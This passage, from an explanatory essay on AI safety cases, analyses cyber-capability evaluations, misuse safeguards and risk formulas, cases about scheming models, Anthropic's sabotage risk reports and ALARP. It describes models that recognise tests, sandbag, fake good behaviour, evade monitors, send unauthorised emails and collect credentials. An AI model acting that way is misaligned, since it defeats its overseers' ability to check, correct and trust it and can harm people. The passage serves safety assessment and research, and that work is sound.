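| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | A later version of the same model | 6 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | A later version of the same model | 3 of 10 |
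| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Every completed run |

The Last Ones is a 32-step network attack that AISI thinks would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model was the first to finish it. The network had no active defenders, so the result showed only that the model could attack small and weakly defended systems.

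The improvement in May came from a new version of a model that AISI had already tested. A developer who had written an inability case for the April version could not have reused it for the new one. Even an unchanged model can do more if its user pays for more computation. AISI limits the computation in its shorter tests so that it can compare models over time, but an attacker has no such limit.

In August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its forthcoming Astra model, according to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company later designated GPT-6 Astra as Critical, the highest level of cyber capability in its safety policy. The August statement was already enough to defeat an inability case, because the developer has the burden of showing that the model could not do catastrophic damage. Irregular, an outside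 evaluator that worked with OpenAI, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Zero Energy has much stronger security than the earlier ranges, and its builders planted no route for attackers. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models found their own routes. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the range took five months to design, build and secure, and that a model solved it the first time AISI used it.

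Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists three caveats: no human or AI team responded to the attack, AISI had turned off some Windows protections, and a mistake in the network gave the models a better starting position than intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

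AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards, so the result shouldn't be equated with what an ordinary customer could do. It still counts against an inability argument, which has to hold without any safeguards. C3.1 concerns help for a non-expert, whereas these models worked alone from a stated objective. That probably weakens the argument further, since a user with access to the network would need very little skill.

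Extrapolation can suggest how long a margin of safety might last. AISI measures cyber tasks by how long they take a human expert, and estimates the length of the tasks that the best models complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 every 4.7 months. If a developer's best model were three doublings short of a dangerous level, its successors would reach that level in 24 months at the slower rate and in about 14 at the faster one. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, so even 14 months might have been too optimistic.

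According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI thinks cyber ability increasingly emerges as a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. So a developer can't preserve the argument that its models lack this ability simply by not training them to attack computers.

Collecting the evidence has also become risky. During one of AISI's cyber evaluations, agents with internet access acted against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI had given the agents this access to match the tools of a real attacker. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most evaluations only after tightening internet controls and adding live monitoring. Cutting a model off from the internet makes a test safer, but the tester then learns less about what the model could do with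 internet access.

### An example case for safeguards

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes starting with an inability case and moving to a case based on mitigations once a model has dangerous capabilities. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through a mitigation-based case for a hypothetical AI assistant that would give criminals real help without safeguards. The case's top claim is that, with safeguards, the assistant does not raise the expected harm above a chosen limit.

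The safeguards include training the assistant to refuse, filters on requests and answers, identity checks, account bans, and payments to people who report weaknesses. To measure them, the developer hires a *red team* to try to get past them. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and the developer records how much time each team member spends for every request the assistant fulfils.

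The next step is to convert that effort into risk. The case concerns *novices*, people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. An *attempt* is more than two weeks' work towards causing large-scale harm. The expected annual harm is

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

where *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the average damage from a success, *f*(*t*) describes how long people are willing to spend, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t*. The developer calculates *R* with the guarded assistant, then subtracts *R* with no assistant. The difference is the risk the assistant adds.

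Suppose that novices make ten attempts a year and a success kills 100 people on average. The red team finds that every hour of useful help costs another two hours of getting past the safeguards. Three months with the guarded assistant are then worth one month with an unguarded one. All the figures are invented:

| Time spent | Share of attempts | Success with no assistant | Success with unguarded assistant | Success with guarded assistant |
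|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 70% | 0% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 3 months | 20% | 0.1% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 12 months | 10% | 1% | 8% | 2.5% |
| **Average** | | 0.12% | 1.55% | 0.42% |
| **Expected deaths per year** | | 1.2 | 15.5 | 4.2 |

The guarded assistant adds 3.0 expected deaths a year, and the unguarded one would add 14.3. If the limit is 5, the developer may release the guarded version. But the result is proportional to the number of attempts, which is hard to estimate. With 20 attempts a year, the guarded assistant would add 6.0 expected deaths, which exceeds the limit.

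The formula also needs a correction for very strong safeguards. It assumes that all of an attacker's progress comes through the assistant, so it can give him a lower chance of success than he would have with no assistant. Because he could ignore the assistant, the developer should never use a chance of success below the one in the "no assistant" column.

Safeguards can fail after release, when many more people are looking for weaknesses. The developer therefore keeps the red team working and promises to correct any dangerous weakness within one month, by restricting access if necessary. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues checked whether a month is short enough by simulating a sudden and complete failure of the safeguards. With their example figures, the risk took three months to pass the limit, because novices still needed time to finish their attempts.

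The whole argument then has five main premises:

1. The assistant adds significant risk only through the pathway the developer has studied.
2. The red team's results and the risk formula do not understate the current risk.
3. If the safeguards failed completely, the risk would stay below the limit for at least a month.
4. The developer will correct any failure within that month.
5. The safeguards will stay in place for as long as the assistant is in use.

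### Where the safeguards case is weak

The third premise depends on how quickly an attacker can do harm. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues say that a month is too slow if harm takes only a few days, and they leave fast threats as an open problem. Cyberattacks now look like a fast threat. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168. A developer could hardly assume that a criminal using such a model would need months, although breaking into one simulated company is not a large-scale disaster.

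The second premise requires red team members to be better, on average, at evading safeguards than the novices are. That is plausible if the developer hires specialists and pays them well for succeeding. The premise doesn't cover organised criminals or governments, which the case excludes. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) predicts that arguments based on red teams will also eventually stop working, because human testers can't set an upper bound on what a system as capable as human experts might try. This prediction is about models that act against their own developers, but a novice with help from another AI system would raise a similar doubt.

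The assistant must also behave in the tests as it does with real users. In 2025, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues argued that models did not seem capable of faking good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety tests. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, its report on the model's safety tests, OpenAI acknowledges that evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested) limits what its alignment results show. A developer writing this case now would need newer evidence.

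The evidence for the fifth premise is thin, consisting of the developer's own policies and a judgement that no outsider is likely to be both willing and able to remove the safeguards. But anyone who steals a copy of the model can run it without the safeguards, so the case also needs an argument that the developer's computer security is adequate. That argument has become harder to make now that AI models can break into a hardened test network.

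The developer can allow for these doubts by making each estimate more pessimistic, but Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues warn that too much pessimism would produce false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily. They call their formula a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and recommend caution whenever the conclusion depends on the formula's details.

### Biological risk

Both arguments work differently for biological weapons. In cybersecurity, testers can let a model attempt a whole attack on a simulated network. Testing directly whether a model can help somebody make a biological weapon would be dangerous, so Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues suggest safe substitutes, such as questions about the subject. The developer then has to infer practical ability from written answers. A low score is reassuring only if the questions are easier than the real work, and a high score may overstate the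 danger, because knowing the answers doesn't guarantee being able to do the laboratory work.

The safeguards case suits biological risk better than cyber risk. Several pieces of evidence in the 2025 example concern novices trying to develop pathogens, and a project that takes months gives the AI developer time to notice a failure and respond. A developer might therefore be able to justify a one-month response time for biological misuse but not for cyberattacks, even with the same model and safeguards.

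## AI safety cases about models that might pursue harmful aims

In the safeguards case, the adversary is the user, and the developer mostly assumes that the model will behave in use as it does in the red team's tests. But a scheming model, one that covertly pursues misaligned aims while appearing to comply, has a reason to pass safety tests, so its developer has to argue from evidence that the model may have shaped.

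### Tests that the model can recognise

The insulin pump's cut-off circuit can't distinguish a simulated fault from a real one, which is partly why 3,000 successful trials are evidence of how it will handle the next real fault. A language model with evaluation awareness may notice when it is being tested, and a scheming model could use this to behave well only in tests. The usual bound on the failure rate from failure-free trials would then not apply to its behaviour in use, because the trials would have sampled only its behaviour under test.

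If a scheming model would usually pass a test, a pass does little to reduce an assessor's doubt. The same is true of a cut-off test that most unreliable circuits would pass. More tests of the same kind would barely help, since a model that recognised the first thousand as tests will probably recognise the next thousand.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) credits Needham and colleagues with showing in 2025 that frontier models can distinguish test transcripts from transcripts that resemble ordinary use. It also reports that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on one frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its results unreliable.

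Evaluation awareness also makes improvements hard to interpret. Suppose a developer trains a model to stop acting covertly, and covert behaviour in tests falls from 10% to 1%. These invented figures show how that could happen without any real change:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Tests the model recognises | 20% | 92% |
| Covert behaviour in recognised tests | 0% | 0% |
| Covert behaviour in unrecognised tests | 12.5% | 12.5% |
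| **Covert behaviour in all tests** | **10%** | **1%** |

The training might instead have worked as intended. The developer could try to check this by counting only the tests that the model did not recognise, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), which looked for sabotage of safety research, calls the methods for measuring evaluation awareness "nascent". Its results are some evidence that the models tested do not sabotage such research, but it warns that a model might do so only when highly confident that it would not be caught.

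### The case from evaluations

Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, divide the risk into three factors:

P(harm from scheming) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme, if it can) × P(unacceptable outcome, if it does)

They expect any numbers from current methods to be badly calibrated, and use the formula mainly to organise the arguments. A developer can try to show that any one of the factors is low.

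**The model can't scheme.** Scheming requires a model to realise that somebody with opposing goals oversees it, and then to play along, evade the oversight or try to change the overseer's goals. The argument has four premises:

1. A model that cannot reason in this way cannot cause the harms in question.
2. The tests measure this kind of reasoning.
3. The testers drew out the model's full ability.
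4. The model failed the tests.

A model could commit sabotage without scheming, because somebody could secretly train it to insert weaknesses into code whenever a certain trigger appears. A developer therefore also needs evidence that nobody has tampered with the training data.

The premise about full ability is harder to defend, because the model might be sandbagging. An inability to scheme would normally rule out strategic sandbagging, but here that is the conclusion, so the developer can't assume it. Balesni and colleagues suggest training the model on half of the tests and scoring it on the other half. This works only if the model cannot resist the training and the training examples come from a source at least as capable as the model. It is also less reliable for multi-step tasks, where the model's own earlier steps may look different from the examples and reveal to it that training is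 over.

In one invented example, a developer wants an AI agent to prepare training data for other models, but the agent might insert its own payment address into data for a model that processes invoices. The developer can't argue that the agent is incapable of scheming, because it does well on tests of scheming. The developer also can't argue that the agent is incapable of doing the damage, because it succeeds about half the time when told to try. The safety case therefore relies mainly on a control argument, based on monitoring and restrictions.

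**The model won't scheme.** This argument plays only a supporting part, because Balesni and colleagues see little agreement on how to make it strong. The developer puts the agent in *honeypots*, staged situations in which a misaligned model would be tempted to reveal itself, perhaps by copying itself to an outside server. The premises are:

1. The honeypots cover the kinds of opportunity that would tempt a misaligned model.
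2. They look at least as tempting as the opportunities in actual use.
3. The developer would notice either misbehaviour or an attempt to fake good behaviour.
4. The model's aims will not change during use.

A scheming model could pass honeypot tests even if it can't recognise honeypots. It could believe that an opportunity is real and still decline it as too risky. It could also act on only a few opportunities, chosen at random. If it acted on 1 in 10,000, it would have a 90% chance of passing all 1,000 honeypots in a test, and would still act about 100 times in a million real opportunities.

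The agent in the example behaves safely in 99.9% of 1,000 honeypots, and the case concludes that its rate of misaligned behaviour is at most 0.1%. Even with a fair sample, one failure in 1,000 trials supports an upper bound of only about 0.5% at 95% confidence. A rate may also be the wrong measure. If the one failure was a deliberate attempt to escape oversight, it is evidence about the agent's aims, and the developer should investigate it before relying on the other 999 results.

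A developer could also argue that its training methods are unlikely to produce scheming. Researchers would look for features of training that lead to signs of scheming in weaker models, then avoid those features. This argument works only if they have checked most of the relevant features and results from weaker models carry over to stronger ones.

### The case from training by debate

The UK AI Security Institute's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) relies on a theory of training instead of test results. It considers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might produce false results. The agent's work could be too advanced for people to check directly, so the developer trains it through debates between two AI systems.

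In one version of debate, a *prover* supports its answer with smaller claims, and an *estimator* assigns a probability to each. The debate follows one line of argument down to a claim simple enough for a human, or a model imitating one, to judge. Training rewards the debaters according to the outcome. The hope is that a false answer will lose because the opponent gains by exposing it.

The agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends out a research paper. Staff then reset the data centre. The case has four main premises:

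1. Training has brought the debaters close to their best possible play.
2. Debaters playing this well give wrong answers in only a small fraction of cases.
3. Further training during use keeps the error rate below a limit, *ε*.
4. At that error rate, the agent cannot cause unacceptable harm.

**Best play.** A model might avoid a winning argument to keep training from reinforcing it, which is called *exploration hacking*. The developer needs evidence that the model isn't passing up large rewards in this way, but Buhl, Pfau and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to obtain robust evidence. The safety case therefore still has the same problem as tests, because the model's choices also determine what happens in training.

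Nobody can check directly whether the agent's hardest answers are correct, so the sketch compares the debate with an imaginary procedure in which the debaters pursue every possible line of argument and people judge them all. The developer must show that this procedure would find the truth and that a single debate gives the same result.

One threat is an *obfuscated argument*, which contains a flaw that neither debater can find with the computing power available. The prover–estimator version of debate is meant to make such arguments lose, but it assumes that small changes in the estimated probabilities do not alter the outcome. The sketch leaves the evidence for this assumption blank. Another threat is that a word may change meaning between branches, which a judge who sees only one branch might miss. The human judges may also share a bias that the debaters learn to exploit.

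**Limited harm.** Suppose sabotaging a paper takes at least 10 bad actions, and an agent takes 2,000 actions per run with an error rate of 0.1%, which averages two errors per run. If the errors are independent, the chance of 10 or more in one run is only about 1 in 20,000. But a scheming agent could behave perfectly in four runs out of five and make 10 errors in the fifth. It would still average two errors per run but would sabotage 20% of the papers. It wouldn't need to communicate between runs, because each copy could choose at random whether to misbehave. The calculation therefore needs a limit on errors within each run, or a separate reason to believe that errors do not cluster.

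The sketch covers only settings where a few errors do little damage, because continued training corrects errors only after they happen. Experiments give it limited support. Debate has improved judges' accuracy when the debaters had information the judges lacked, but this result has not yet carried over to settings where that gap is smaller or absent. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues conclude that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". They suggest that several independent arguments might together make a decent case even if each has flaws.

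### Anthropic's sabotage risk report

Anthropic tried such a combination on a real model, Claude Opus 4. Bowman (2025), in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, says the work took six months and drew on information from hundreds of people. The work covers *sabotage*, meaning misaligned actions by the model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe.

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) explain that they call *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* a "risk report" because it doesn't argue that the risk is below a level fixed in advance. It estimates the residual risk without saying how much would be acceptable.

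Anthropic (2025) concludes that the risk is "very low, but not completely negligible". It gives no probability, because its staff did not understand the pathways to harm well enough to agree on one. The argument starts from three claims about Opus 4:

1. It is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those needing more than tens of minutes of independent work.
2. On complex tasks, it cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when told to.
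3. It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same from one interaction to the next.

The report then considers nine pathways to catastrophe, including poisoning a future model's training data, escaping from the company's computers and distorting government decisions. The three claims imply that long, secret plans are unlikely to succeed. They give less reassurance about a single harmful act, so the report also assesses the safeguards on each pathway.

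Claim 2 matters most to the structure because it supports the evidence for claim 3. If Opus 4 can't hide its aims, finding no dangerous aims is reassuring. In one of the tests behind claim 2, the model had to complete a harmless task and a harmful one while a monitor watched for the harmful one. With extended thinking on, so that it reasoned in writing before acting, Opus 4 always revealed the harmful task by mentioning it. Anthropic admits that better prompting might have drawn out more skill, but argues that to fake these results, the model would have had to work out that it was being tested and decide to reason openly, without using its written reasoning for either step.

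METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the full report and additional confidential material. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agrees that the risk is low but only "mostly" agrees with claims 2 and 3. Its main objection is that claim 2 concerns complex tasks, whereas recognising a test may be simple. Opus 4 might have learned to recognise tests and conceal misaligned goals without any reasoning that a monitor could read. METR still considers this unlikely, given experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities.

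The review also improved the evidence. Anthropic first told METR that it had put negligible training pressure on the model's *chain of thought*, its written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model that loses reward for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Outside readers could not have discovered this from the published argument.

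METR and Anthropic also disagreed about whether a scheming model would benefit from appearing weak. Anthropic thought it would not, because the company gives unreliable models less access. METR answered that a patient model might conceal its progress until it had a better opportunity. That is plausible, but Anthropic also argued that reliability had improved gradually over several models, so deception would require one of them to have become much more capable and begun hiding it at the same time.

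### The same rating on different evidence

The 2025 report did not cover Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, whose evaluation awareness Anthropic described as a warning sign. In early 2026 it wrote a new report for Claude Opus 4.6, which METR also reviewed. The official estimate hardly changed, but the argument beneath it did:

| | Opus 4, October 2025 | Opus 4.6, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated risk | Very low, but not completely negligible | Very low but not negligible |
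| Pathways considered | Nine | Eight |
| Claim about ability | Unreliable at highly complex tasks | Limits on hidden reasoning and long-term plans make ambitious harm very difficult under the safeguards |
| Claim about concealment | Cannot reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks | Very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the assessment |
| METR's view of the concealment claim | Mostly agrees | Uncertain |

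METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) accepts the overall rating. But it expects models can recognise the honeypots as artificial, and it criticises the evidence that Opus 4.6 lacks dangerous abilities, which came mainly from a small survey of Anthropic's employees. In one evaluation, Opus 4.6 was much better than its predecessors at completing suspicious side tasks unnoticed when told to. Anthropic privately told METR that flaws in the experiment had probably inflated this result.

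Testers had also seen Opus 4.6 misbehave. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes the company as saying that the model in rare cases sent unauthorised emails to complete a task, and that it aggressively collected login credentials during internal use. These actions don't show that the model has a consistent hidden goal. METR infers from its examples of misaligned behaviour, some of which the alignment assessment had missed, that there may be others, possibly worse.

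METR adds that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. A developer deciding whether to release a model doesn't have this evidence yet, and it is weak evidence about a model that waits for a rare opportunity.

Because "very low" has no numerical limits, the risk could have grown several times over between the two ratings without changing the label. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) reports that Anthropic was uncertain how far an incident had affected the reasoning behaviour of the final version of a later model, Mythos Preview.

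### When written reasoning becomes harder to monitor

Much of this evidence depends on reading a model's chain of thought. A model's *monitorability* is the extent to which that text contains the information a monitor needs to catch misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra includes incriminating information less often and has more control over what it writes. Forkast reports that OpenAI's measure of that control rose from 16.1% for Sol to 60.9% for Astra.

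When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it could sometimes get past the company's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that the model hid its reasoning inside text about something else (steganography), so the company thinks evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

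OpenAI stresses that these results come mostly from tests in which it told the model to evade, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol. These points are a good reply to the claim that Astra wants to deceive its developers, but they do not help a developer who needs the premise that a model *cannot* hide its reasoning, because Anthropic's version of that premise for Opus 4 included the words "even when prompted to do so".

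Lower monitorability also makes the good results harder to interpret. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. Suppose Sol misbehaved 100 times and the monitor caught 80 cases. Forty flags for Astra could then mean 50 cases at the same detection rate, or 100 cases at half that rate. OpenAI's monitors can examine actions as well as reasoning, so detection probably didn't fall that far. A safety case would still need a measured detection rate, which developers could get by planting known misbehaviour and counting how much of it the monitors catch.

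Astra uses a *looped* design, which can pass information through the same layers of the network several times before producing the next piece of text. This lets the model do more computation that no one can read. METR's checklist for Opus 4 asked Anthropic to confirm that the model did not do unusually large amounts of computation between visible pieces of text. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until models' reasoning became completely opaque. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

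### What interpretability could support

OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to check alignment beyond reading the chain of thought. The main candidate is interpretability, the study of a model's *activations* (the numbers it computes internally while processing text). It could provide evidence about three of the premises above, more credibly for some than for others.

The most useful premise to test today is probably that a model behaves in tests much as it does in use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites work by Hua and colleagues in which changing a model's activations reduced test-aware behaviour. A developer could run its honeypot tests with and without suppressing the model's recognition that it is being tested. If misbehaviour increased under suppression, the original results would have been misleading. If it did not, the premise would gain some support, provided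 the change had suppressed the model's recognition of the test and not just its remarks about it.

A second premise is that the developer would notice a model faking good behaviour. The proposed tool is a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to detect a pattern in the model's activations. In 2024 Balesni and colleagues wrote that researchers had mostly not validated such methods. In their example, probes for faking respond to 0.5% of the honeypots. The developer decides that these are false alarms caused by prompts that mention faking, rewrites the prompts, and gets no more alarms. This is reasonable if the alarms were false, but rewriting the prompts would also silence a correct alarm.

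The debate sketch needs evidence that a model did not avoid rewarding strategies during training. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues expect that getting this evidence will require new methods for looking inside models, and they offer only early ideas for such methods.

Researchers can test their methods on *model organisms*, models deliberately trained to misbehave. But METR found it unsurprising that auditors had caught the broad, easily triggered behaviours in Anthropic's trials, and thought this was little evidence of how well they would catch subtle or rare misalignment. Anthropic's assessment of Opus 4.6 also included interpretability work, but METR was still uncertain whether the model could hide its goals. When a probe finds no scheming, that is reassuring only to the extent that the probe can detect real scheming, which developers can't measure without confirmed cases to test it on.

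## Whether ALARP can be applied to frontier AI

Anthropic rated the sabotage risk from two of its models "very low" without saying what level of risk would be acceptable. The usual standard in British industry is ALARP, under which a company may omit a further safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Researchers have suggested applying this rule to AI since at least 2022, when *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* listed safety measures for models that write software, such as OpenAI's Codex, and recommended ALARP as a basis for choosing among them.

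ALARP fits best when a model does one known task. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) considers neural networks and other complex models in safety-critical engineering, where a company can compare the model with another way of doing the same task. A frontier model does thousands of tasks for millions of people, which makes an ALARP claim harder to support.

### Which premises hold

An ALARP claim needs a duty holder, good practice to follow, a risk that somebody can estimate, a list of possible measures, and a way to compare the cost of those measures with the harm.

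The duty holder is fairly easy to identify. Feakins and colleagues describe a "risk owner" who either accepts a residual risk or spends more on reducing it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with Californian and European AI law, names OpenAI OpCo LLC as responsible under the Californian act and OpenAI Ireland Limited as responsible in the EU. Identifying the duty holder is less useful when a developer publishes a model for download, because the developer can't recall the copies or add safeguards to them.

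Good practice is much less settled. Feakins and colleagues point out that engineers in other industries derive safety requirements from established standards, which frontier AI lacks. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, is a partial substitute. Under the part that covers the most advanced models, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers will often have to adopt at least the state of the art. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, thinks this chapter may indicate the norms that will shape expectations worldwide. But the state of the art among a few competing companies could turn out to be a shared habit, which British regulators don't automatically accept as good practice. Without good practice, a developer has to argue from estimates of cost and risk, which is usually the weakest kind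 of ALARP argument.

Estimates of the risks from frontier AI are poor. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives several reasons: there have been few incidents to learn from, researchers have a poor understanding of why models fail, and the relevant knowledge is divided between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about potential attackers and vulnerable targets. The EU Code requires developers to estimate the probability and severity of each major risk, but it accepts ratings such as "moderate", which can't be multiplied by the value of a life.

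Lists of measures do exist. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, mention public catalogues from MIT and Google, among others. The difficulty is showing that a rejected measure was not reasonably practicable. Feakins and colleagues give an example about models that could help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons:

1. The model acquires dangerous knowledge from its training data, and the developer can't remove all of it because there is too much data.
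2. The developer therefore trains the model on human feedback to refuse harmful requests.
3. This is imperfect, so the developer adds further training in which the model learns to reason about safety rules before answering.

After the first step, an ALARP argument would also have to state the cost of removing most of the dangerous documents, since a developer that can't remove all of them might still be able to remove most at a reasonable cost. The example does include a side effect of training on human feedback, which can make a model more sycophantic, or readier to tell users what they want to hear. The risk owner may decide to accept this.

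### Infinite severity and the cost of a delay

Feakins and colleagues also propose ALARP as a way to handle catastrophic severity. If releasing a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, they write, the severity would appear to be infinite. Multiplying that severity by any probability above zero gives an infinite risk, which no developer could ever call acceptable. Under ALARP, the risk owner might still release the model if the effort needed to reduce the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

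ALARP can be applied to a catastrophe only after somebody has put a finite value on it. The benefit of a safety measure is the reduction in probability multiplied by the severity. If the severity is infinite, even a measure that lowers the probability by one in a trillion has an infinite benefit, and no finite cost is disproportionate to it. The developer would then have to adopt every measure that reduced the risk at all, including never releasing the model.

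Suppose a developer could delay a model for six months to improve its safeguards. The delay would cost £1 billion and halve the chance that the model causes an event that kills a million people during its first year of use. Each prevented death is worth £2 million and the disproportion factor is 10. If *p* is the chance of the event without the delay, the most the developer must spend is

10 × £2 million × ½*p* × 1 million = £10 trillion × *p*

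| Event | Chance without the delay | Expected deaths prevented | Most the developer must spend | May it refuse the delay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A million deaths | 1 in 100,000 | 5 | £100 million | Yes |
| A million deaths | 1 in 10,000 | 50 | £1 billion | Borderline |
| A million deaths | 1 in 1,000 | 500 | £10 billion | No |
| Extinction (8 billion deaths) | 1 in 100,000 | 40,000 | £800 billion | No |

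For a million deaths, the answer changes at a probability of 1 in 10,000, and nobody can currently say whether the probability for a real model is higher or lower. If an estimate of 1 in 10,000 could be 100 times too high or too low, a range as wide as the one Miller reports for industrial risks, the most the developer must spend is between £10 million and £100 billion.

ALARP applies only to tolerable risks, which raises a further problem for the third row. HSE's limit for accidents that kill 50 or more people at major industrial sites is 1 in 5,000 per year. The delay would reduce the chance only from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, so by this standard the developer could not release the model even after the delay. HSE's bands for individual risk lead to the opposite conclusion. Spread over 8 billion people, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a million deaths is a 1 in 8 million risk for each person, which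 HSE would call broadly acceptable. HSE designed neither criterion for a product that could harm people anywhere in the world, so a regulator would need new limits before it could apply ALARP to frontier AI.

ALARP is more useful for cheap measures. Suppose a filter costs £1 million and lowers the chance of the same event by 5%. If that chance is 1 in 100,000, the developer must spend up to £10 million on such a filter. It could refuse to spend the £1 million only if the chance were below 1 in a million, so a rough estimate of the chance may be enough.

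Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to decisions with this much uncertainty and to harms that are hard to quantify. They mention robust decision making, an alternative from climate and disaster planning in which analysts test each option against many plausible futures instead of relying on one forecast. The filter would pass that test over a wide range of probabilities, while the delay would pass in only some futures. Ziosi and colleagues add that the suitability of such techniques for frontier AI is largely untested.

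### Extinction

Giving extinction a finite value makes the calculation possible, but the result strongly favours delay. If the delay halved the chance of an event that killed all 8 billion people, the developer could refuse it only if that chance were below about 1 in 80 million. No feasible test could show that the chance was so low. Koessler and colleagues include the value of future generations among the judgements needed to set a limit. If the developer counted 100 future people for everyone now alive, the figure would fall to about 1 in 8 billion.

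HSE's value for a prevented death is a price for small reductions in risk, and it was also never meant for this purpose. It leaves out whatever else would be lost if nobody survived.

A developer could object that with stakes this high, suggesting even a small probability of extinction can make almost any measure compulsory. That is a fair objection to the calculation, but leaving extinction out amounts to assigning it a probability of zero, and there is no evidence for that either. ALARP therefore can't settle how much caution extinction deserves. The EU Code appeals to the precautionary principle where scientific data do not yet permit a complete assessment, but concludes only that developers should take current trends in AI development and adoption into account when they identify risks.

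### Counting the benefits of release

The £1 billion in the example might be lost revenue. Some of it would only be delayed, like the income from oil that a company leaves in the ground for now, and the rest might go to a competitor for good.

The delay could also harm people outside the company. Suppose the model would help doctors save 2,000 lives during those six months. If the chance of the catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, the delay prevents 500 expected deaths and causes 2,000. Valuing those 2,000 lives at £4 billion brings the total cost of the delay to £5 billion. This is below the £10 billion limit, so the developer would have to delay even though doing so would be expected to cause more deaths than it prevented.

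Applying the factor of 10 here is a mistake because there are lives on both sides. Engineers use the factor to favour safety over money, but here it favours one group of people over another. The developer should instead subtract the 2,000 lives from the safety benefit, as HSE expects when a measure moves part of a risk onto somebody else. The delay then has a negative net benefit, so ALARP does not require it.

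This correction could be abused, because a developer could oppose almost any delay by predicting medical breakthroughs. Developers should have to support such predictions with evidence as good as they demand for the risks. The benefits are also hard to measure. Koessler and colleagues report that maritime regulators estimated an activity's benefits from company revenue, but point out that revenue may not reflect the value of, for example, a fundamental scientific advance. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* includes downstream benefits in its definition of model risk and warns that too much pessimism can block technology that would help society. Including benefits works better for a model with one job, because the company can check how well the model does it.

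### People who never agreed to the risk

ALARP does not require consent from the people exposed to a risk, so a developer could expose strangers to one because protecting them would cost too much. An oil worker has accepted a job on the platform and is paid for it, but a person who dies in an epidemic that a criminal started with a model's help may never have used AI. Koessler and colleagues list consent as another possible criterion, under which a risk may be acceptable if the people exposed to it have agreed.

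British practice makes some allowance for this. It sets a stricter upper limit on risk for the public than for workers, and uses a higher disproportion factor when the risk to the public is high. A strict consent rule would also give everyone a veto, which would have stopped most power stations from being built. As a compromise, a public authority usually decides after consulting people. But a frontier model could cause harm in any country, so a consultation in one would leave out most of the people at risk. The objection is therefore stronger against letting the developer choose the acceptable risk than against using ALARP below a limit set by a public authority.

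### Fixed risk thresholds

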